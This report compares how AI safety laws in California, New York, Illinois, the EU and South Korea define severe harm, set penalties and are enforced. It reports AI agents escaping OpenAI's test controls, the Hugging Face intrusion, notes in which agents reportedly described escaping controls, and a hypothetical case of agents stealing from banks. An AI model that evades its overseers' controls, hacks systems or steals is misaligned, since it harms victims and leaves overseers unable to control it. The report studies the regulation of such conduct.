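SB 1047 also required an assessment before release, so skipping it would have been a violation. But its largest fines applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. If the model was safe, the attorney general could have asked for a court order but probably not for a fine set as a percentage of the training cost.

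### Who enforces the laws and what they can impose

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for disclosure filings and fees | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for filing failures |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
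| EU, models with systemic risk | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Mainly national authorities | The same for most breaches |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |

A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million in the EU for skipping the test, but only up to $1 million in California for breaking its own framework. A small fine may still matter if the publicity drives away customers. But a company that would gain $50 million by launching a month early has little financial reason to fear the Californian fine.

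New York's act does not allow private lawsuits, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will read the risk summaries and incident reports. It can also issue detailed rules, so it can clarify what developers must file without waiting for a court case.

Illinois will give its attorney general better evidence. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and send the state a redacted copy of the report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The report must state whether the company substantially complied with the law and explain any departures. An auditor who compared the test logs with the framework would probably notice the missing biological test. In California, the state might never learn of the omission unless an employee reported it.

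South Korea's science ministry can request data, inspect companies and order corrections. Eichen, writing for the privacy association IAPP, notes that the one-year grace period applies to fines, so the ministry can still issue corrective orders. Once the grace period ends, the ministry can fine a company for disobeying such an order, which is simpler to prove than the original breach. Developers of large-scale advanced systems must send the ministry their safety documentation within three months of determining that the duty applies to them. The ministry's confirmation that a system is high-impact does not bind the courts, so a company could contest it there.

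### Fines under open terms in EU law

A provider fined heavily for overlooking a "significant" risk would probably argue that it could not have known what the word meant. The EU principle of legal certainty requires laws that impose burdens to be clear enough for people to know their duties. In *Könecke* (1984), a dispute about agricultural aid, the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

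Later cases make this defence less promising for a large company. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), members of a heating-pipe cartel complained that the Commission had calculated their fines under guidelines it published after they had broken the law. The court dismissed their appeals, holding that how clear a law must be depends on its subject and on who has to follow it. A law can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it, and the court expects professionals to take particular care over the risks of their business.

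The lack of an earlier decision is not a complete defence either. The drug company AstraZeneca gave patent offices misleading information to delay competition from cheaper medicines. EU courts had not ruled on such conduct before, but in 2012 the Court of Justice upheld the finding against AstraZeneca because the company knew its conduct was highly anticompetitive. In *Rosneft* (2017), the court held that a member state could set criminal penalties for breaching EU sanctions on Russia before the court had clarified the terms of those sanctions.

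These cases suggest that legal certainty would protect providers mainly in borderline cases. A provider that ignored the risk of biological weapons could hardly claim it had no warning, because the act's preamble and the Code both mention them. The defence would be stronger for a provider that decided recruitment bias was not a systemic risk, since Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

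The Commission can make more cases predictable by publishing guidelines. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court of Justice held that publishing guidelines limits the Commission's discretion, and that the Commission needs good reasons to depart from them in a particular case. If the Commission announced that it would treat the closure of 20 hospitals as significant, providers could plan with that example in mind. But the announcement wouldn't bind the Court, which has the final say on what the act means.

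Decisions in individual cases can also clarify the law. In 2014 the Commission found that Motorola had abused its dominant position by seeking a court order over an essential phone patent. It imposed no fine because there was no EU case law on the point and national courts had disagreed, but the decision still showed other patent owners that such conduct could be illegal. In an early dispute about systemic risk, the Commission could likewise require a better assessment and fine only providers that later make the same mistake.

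This method can work without a catastrophe, because the Commission can examine an assessment before anyone is hurt. It may be slow if there are only a few providers and most of them agree to changes privately. Publishing a summary of such an agreement would help other companies more than keeping it confidential.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In an early use of its supervisory role, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's hacks. If these were formal requests under Article 91, the Commission could fine either company for an incorrect or misleading answer without proving that the hacks posed a systemic risk.

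In California, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These safeguards were meant to guard against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

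OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgment.

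The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework was unambiguous.

If a framework's wording is unclear, a court would have to decide whether to interpret it for or against the company. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to interpret an ambiguous penalty in favour of the defendant. A framework resembles both, because the company writes it and the state can fine the company for breaking it. If courts favoured developers, companies would have a reason to write vague frameworks. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint did not settle the question.

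The Hugging Face attack prompted more action, mostly under older laws. In an August 3 letter, fifteen attorneys general from other states told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They demanded that the company preserve evidence and stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it could run them safely. They also wanted records of earlier intrusions and of notes in which agents reportedly described how to escape OpenAI's controls. Florida's attorney general later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from doing frontier work without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

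In 2025, California's attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026. The office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company.

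Bonta's November lawsuit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires the state to show 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that the potential harm from unsafe tests outweighs their social value. The nuisance claim therefore involves weighing harms against benefits, which SB 53's own duties do not.

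The state wants the company to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. But in a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic implants, California courts counted many marketing communications as separate violations, and the company owed about $302 million.

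OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson points to the company's technical reports, independent investigations and stronger safeguards in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office says it still does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state's claims were unproven when it filed them, and losing control of a model does not by itself show that a company deceived the public.

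### Whether SB 53 is too weak for the whole country

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also objects that the law sets no minimum for those commitments. A company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing, or drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version. A developer that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it has already released has no duty under the act to reduce it.

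The group's other objections are about time. California can amend its statute fairly quickly, but Congress may take years to correct a definition even when most members agree. SB 53 also has no emergency power for imminent dangers. Some of these weaknesses came from changes to the bill. Stanford Law School's (2025) outline of an earlier version includes independent audits and a power for the attorney general to update the rules.

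Supporters of SB 53 can answer part of this criticism from its text. In the version that AGORA reproduces, the legislature says it intends to increase transparency and that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. A framework that said only "we do nothing" might not comply, because the law requires companies to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. It is also much easier to prove that a company broke a promise than that a risk was unreasonable, and publication lets outsiders compare promises with conduct, as the Midas Project did within days of a release.

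This answer does not resolve the objection about minimum standards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes SB 53 as little more than a requirement to adopt a voluntary plan and be honest about it. A detailed but weak framework can satisfy the law, and easy enforcement is less useful if companies decide what the state may enforce. The California lawsuit shows that general laws can cover some of what SB 53 leaves out, but they give developers less guidance before an incident.

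The FRONTIER Act would address most of the group's objections. It would require audits, let a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks, and create the emergency orders. It would also preserve generally applicable state laws, so states could probably still bring claims like Bonta's. But it would give the official less power to update the thresholds than the group wanted. The official could raise the compute and revenue thresholds to exclude more developers, but could not lower them if smaller models became dangerous.

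## The same harms under each definition

A law that is easy to enforce can still leave out serious harms. The six hypothetical cases below all involve a general-purpose model that a company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million and sells in California, the EU and South Korea. The model is large enough to meet the thresholds in SB 53, SB 1047 and the EU's rules on systemic risk. In each case, the developer could have foreseen the event.

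The table shows whether the risk of the event would count as severe under the first three definitions, and whether the system would fall into the strict category under the two lists. "Probably", "probably not" and "disputed" mark the results on which lawyers could disagree.

| Invented case | SB 53 | SB 1047 | EU systemic risk | EU Annex III | South Korea, high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
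| Pathogen release kills 30 and seriously injures 25 | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| Agents steal $240 million from each of five banks | Disputed | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| Hiring tool rejects disabled applicants nationwide | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Probably |
| Manipulation campaign before an election | No | Probably not | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Power-grid controller fails in winter | Probably not | Probably | Disputed | Probably | Yes |
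| Intrusion harms nobody | No | No | No | No | No |

### The pathogen and the bank thefts

In the pathogen case, a small group follows the model's advice to grow a pathogen and releases it in a concert hall. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets the threshold at "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The 30 deaths alone fall short, but the 25 serious injuries bring the total to 55. If a court decided that five of the injured had recovered too quickly to count as seriously injured, the total would be exactly 50 and the attack would miss the threshold. The exact count matters little in a risk assessment, because a developer who foresees such an attack will also foresee that it could hurt hundreds of people. It matters more after an attack, when the developer has to decide whether to report it.

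SB 1047 covered harm from biological weapons only if it involved "mass casualties." Emergency services use "mass casualty incident" for an event with more victims than local hospitals can handle. Fifty-five patients might overwhelm the hospitals in a small town but not those in Los Angeles. A court would probably prefer a meaning that does not depend on location, and 55 victims of one attack would probably satisfy it.

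The EU's Code of Practice names biological attacks as a systemic risk, so signatories must assess that risk. A company could still argue that its model did not "significantly" lower the barriers if the model saved the group only an afternoon of reading. Neither list includes making biological weapons.

In the bank case, a customer tells autonomous agents to make money and then ignores them for ten days. The agents use one software flaw to steal $1.2 billion from five banks. Theft without meaningful human oversight is one of SB 53's pathways, so the result depends on whether this was a "single incident". The state would argue that it was, because the thefts shared one flaw and followed from one instruction. The developer would answer that there were five thefts, none larger than $240 million.

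SB 1047 had no such condition, and the total is well above its threshold of $500 million. The developer's best argument would be that stolen money is a loss rather than damage. The bill's category for crimes by a model required $500 million "of damage", but it also listed "property damage, or property loss" as two different things. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would exclude most thefts from a category that was supposed to cover crimes.

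The EU definition requires a significant impact on "the Union market", which the thefts would probably have if the banks were European. If all five banks were American, a provider could argue that the harm fell outside that market, though a signatory would still have to assess the risk of cyberattacks. The lists cover credit scoring and loan decisions, but not theft from banks.

### The hiring tool and the election

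Suppose thousands of employers let a tool built on the model reject job applications without human review, and it rejects people who mention a disability. SB 53 clearly does not cover this. Wages the applicants never earned are hardly "property", even if they total more than a billion dollars, and discrimination is not one of the act's pathways. SB 1047's open clause would not have covered it either, because it was limited to harms to "public safety and security".

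Under the EU definition of systemic risk, lawyers could dispute whether such bias is "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Annex III covers the tool either way, because filtering job applications is a listed use and the exemption for minor tasks does not apply to systems that profile people.

South Korea's list also includes hiring. The ministry's main reason for excluding hiring tools is that a person makes the final decision, but in this case no person does. The ministry also requires the task to be seriously risky, and a seller could dispute whether rejecting an application meets that requirement. The number of employers doesn't matter under either list, but it would help the Commission show a "significant impact" if the Commission treated the bias as a systemic risk.

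In the election case, a political consultant uses the model to write false messages for two million voters, each adapted to the reader's fears. Nobody is hurt and no property is lost, so SB 53 does not apply. A court would probably also find that the campaign does not threaten "public safety and security" under SB 1047. The campaign is harmful manipulation under the EU Code because it targets a large population. A company that has not signed the Code could object that older models can also write persuasive lies.

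Annex III lists systems "intended" to influence an election or the way people vote. A consultant who built a system for this campaign would have that intention, even if the model's developer did not. But the entry excludes output that voters do not encounter directly, such as a model's schedule for campaign staff. If the model wrote the messages and volunteers sent them under their own names, lawyers could disagree about whether voters had encountered the system's output directly.

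South Korea's list does not cover elections. Its entry on public bodies concerns decisions such as who qualifies for a service, and the consultant is not a public body.

### The grid failure and the harmless intrusion

Suppose a utility lets the model run a regional power grid without an operator. During a cold week it underestimates demand, and the blackout kills 90 people and causes $3 billion in damage. Both figures exceed SB 53's thresholds, but the model did not help with a weapon or commit an attack or listed crime. The remaining pathway, "evading the control" of the developer or user, probably does not cover a model that follows its instructions badly.

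SB 1047's open clause for other grave harms "of comparable severity" would probably have covered the blackout. The EU's systemic risk rules are again harder to apply, because the harm must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The preamble to the AI Act gives disruption of critical sectors as an example of systemic risk, but a much simpler program can also misjudge the demand for electricity.

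Annex III covers "safety components" in the supply of electricity. Recital 55 describes these as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as a monitor for water pressure. The utility could argue that the controller doesn't fit this description because the grid cannot run without it, but that would exclude a system more dangerous than the monitor. There is a better argument for including the controller, because the act also defines a safety component by whether its failure endangers people, and the controller's failure killed 90 people.

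The answer is clearest under South Korea's definition, because energy supply is the first entry in CSET's translation of the list, the system can plainly affect human life, and it acts on the grid without human intervention.

The last case is an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, except that the agents leave without causing any damage. It meets none of the definitions because it has no victims and does not fall under a listed use. It may still be reportable, since SB 1047 and the EU Code have separate reporting triggers for near misses, and SB 53 has a narrow one for deception. It could also be good evidence for assessing what the same agents might do next time.

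### Why the results differ

The reasons behind the answers in the table would mostly hold for other cases, but six other cases would give different totals, so the number of yeses is a poor way to rank the laws. SB 53's thresholds fit rare disasters in which a frontier model hurts many people at once. The lists fit decisions that systems make about individuals every day, and they also cover infrastructure. Systemic risk best fits harm to a whole society, such as a distorted election, if a frontier model makes the harm possible.

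The grid case has the most deaths, but SB 53, which sets a death threshold, is less likely to cover it than the definitions that list types of harm without one. Lowering California's threshold to ten deaths would not change any "no" in the SB 53 column to a "yes".

In the table, only the EU combines a definition based on harm with a list of uses. Together they arguably cover all five harmful cases, because the list covers the hiring tool and the rules on systemic risk cover the pathogen.

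The results also depend on how much computation the company used to train the model. If it had used 10^24 operations, every answer in the SB 53 column would be no, even for a pathogen that killed 5,000 people. The EU's rules on systemic risk would probably not apply either, unless the Commission designated the model. The answers under the two lists would stay the same.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a demonstration in June by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang find this more concerning than the escapes from OpenAI's tests, and they call for independent incident reporting that includes such models. If criminals released such a worm and it destroyed $20 billion of data, the loss would be 20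 times SB 53's threshold, but the act would encourage but not require the model's developer to report it.

### Who can change the coverage

Some of these answers could change without a new statute, because several of the laws allow an agency or a government to adjust them.

| Law or bill | What can change without a new statute | Who decides | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Dollar figures, with inflation; compute thresholds | Automatic for inflation; a state agency for compute | "Mass casualties" and the types of harm |
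| SB 53 | None of the definitions | The legislature, after yearly advice on three scope definitions | 50 people, $1 billion and the pathways |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds, upwards only | An Under Secretary of Commerce | 50 people, $1 billion and the pathways |
| EU systemic risk, Article 51(3) | Compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators | European Commission | The definition in Article 3(65) |
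| EU Annex III, Article 7 | Uses within the eight fields | European Commission | The fields themselves |
| South Korea | New areas | The government, by presidential decree | The test of significant effect |

The final text of SB 1047 tied its $500 million threshold to California's consumer price index, which would have kept the threshold constant in real terms. At 3 percent inflation, it would have reached about $672 million after ten yearly adjustments. SB 53's $1 billion threshold is not indexed, so inflation will gradually extend the act to losses that are smaller in real terms. If it were indexed, the $1.2 billion theft would fall below the threshold after seven yearly adjustments at 3 percent inflation.

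A law with a fixed compute threshold can also come to cover more companies over time. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of "scope creep" as computing gets cheaper and more models exceed 10^26 operations. But better training methods can produce dangerous models below that threshold, which the act may miss.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of this power among the concessions to opponents. The Department of Technology now only recommends changes to the legislature, and only to the scope definitions. The department must follow any definition that federal law adopts, where doing so is consistent with the act's purposes, so Congress could influence the scope of California's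 law without overriding it.

The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. It took public comments until the end of May 2026. The state's register (California Department of Technology, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) showed no filing in August, and no report appears to have come out since. The casualty figure is outside the department's review, so the pathogen that kills 30 and injures 25 will stay just above the threshold whatever the department recommends.

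The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the scope thresholds but not lower them, which can conflict with another provision. Under the House text, the official must set each threshold at the level that best includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the others. If new training methods made models at 10^25 operations dangerous, the official would need to lower the threshold to follow this provision but would have no power to do so. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years, and changes take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

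The European Commission's powers are wider. Under Article 51(3) it can raise or lower the compute threshold and add benchmarks, although this affects which models the strict rules cover, not how much harm makes a risk systemic. Under Article 7 it can add uses to Annex III and remove those that no longer pose a significant risk. It could, for example, list grid controllers under the existing field of critical infrastructure, which would settle the dispute about safety components. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block such a change.

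South Korea's government has the furthest-reaching power over the list, because it can add a completely new area. It could list AI for political persuasion by arguing that manipulation significantly affects basic rights, which would change the election case in the table to a yes. A power to change the compute threshold could bring in a smaller model that helps with pathogens, but only a power to change the list could bring in a new kind of harm.

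California may change its reporting rules before it changes any of its thresholds. On September 18, Newsom ordered a review that would extend "critical safety incidents" to losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, include wider incident reporting, a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, and a state power to shut down dangerous systems, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. CalMatters' list does not mention the thresholds of 50 people and one billion dollars. If the legislature followed the recommendations, the harmless intrusion could become reportable in California, but the answers for the other five cases would not change.

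### Whether other laws cover the rest

Defenders of SB 53 can say that most of the noes in its column are deliberate. The legislature said in its findings that it wanted to track serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also made the act's duties additional to those in other law, so a developer cannot use compliance with SB 53 to escape a discrimination claim. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes this argument but warns that the law's value depends on keeping the definition of "frontier" up to date.

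Other California laws cover many of the remaining harms. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists deepfakes, fraud, cybersecurity, privacy and workers among their subjects. A specialized agency also has more expertise in hiring than an emergency office does. If developers had to send that office a report about every biased rejection, its staff might overlook a report about a pathogen.

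The argument is strongest for the hiring tool. Federal and Californian law already prohibit employers from rejecting qualified people because of a disability, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. On September 30, Newsom also signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which addresses employers that rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the business group CalChamber had objected to its "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". SB 53 can use a numeric definition partly because laws like SB 947 cover harms that are hard to count and define them qualitatively.

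A state that relies on discrimination law deals with most of this harm after it happens. An applicant usually has to suspect discrimination, find evidence and bring a complaint after being turned down for the job. Once the duties for Annex III begin, by contrast, a provider will have to manage the risk before it sells the tool.

The bank case is harder to leave to other law. Suppose the agents stole $150 million from each bank. The total of $750 million is below SB 53's threshold even if the thefts count as a single incident, so the criminal law would have to deal with them. But a prosecutor normally has to prove that a person intended to steal, and the customer only told the agents to make money. SB 53 avoids this problem for catastrophic thefts by treating the model's conduct as if a human had committed it. For a smaller theft, the banks could sue and their regulators could demand better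 security, but neither would necessarily make the developer test its next model for the same behaviour before release.

The argument that other laws already cover the harm is also weak for the election campaign. The governor's list includes deepfakes, but existing law defined these as audio or visual content, according to the official digest of SB 1047, and the consultant used written messages. Free speech protections limit how far an American state can regulate political text. That may be a good reason to leave manipulation out of SB 53, but it doesn't show that another law covers it.

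The grid failure kills almost twice as many people as SB 53 requires and causes three times the damage, yet it falls outside the definition. Leaving smaller harms to other laws can justify the thresholds, but not the exclusion of a disaster that exceeds both. Utility regulators can demand backup systems, as the defenders could point out, but they supervise the utility, and the developer may be the only one who knows that its model performs badly in unusual weather.

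Another weakness is that other laws can respond to near misses only after someone discovers them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent intrusions through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators. Existing reporting duties did not reliably reveal such events. Newsom's proposal to widen SB 53's definition suggests he no longer considers this part of its narrowness an advantage.

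The argument also depends on the other laws remaining in force. SB 53 overrides only city and county rules, adopted since the start of 2025, that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, a city could still regulate hiring tools. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would keep states' general laws but stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as risk transparency. Federal law might then leave a grid failure out of its definition and also prevent a state from requiring developers to assess that risk.
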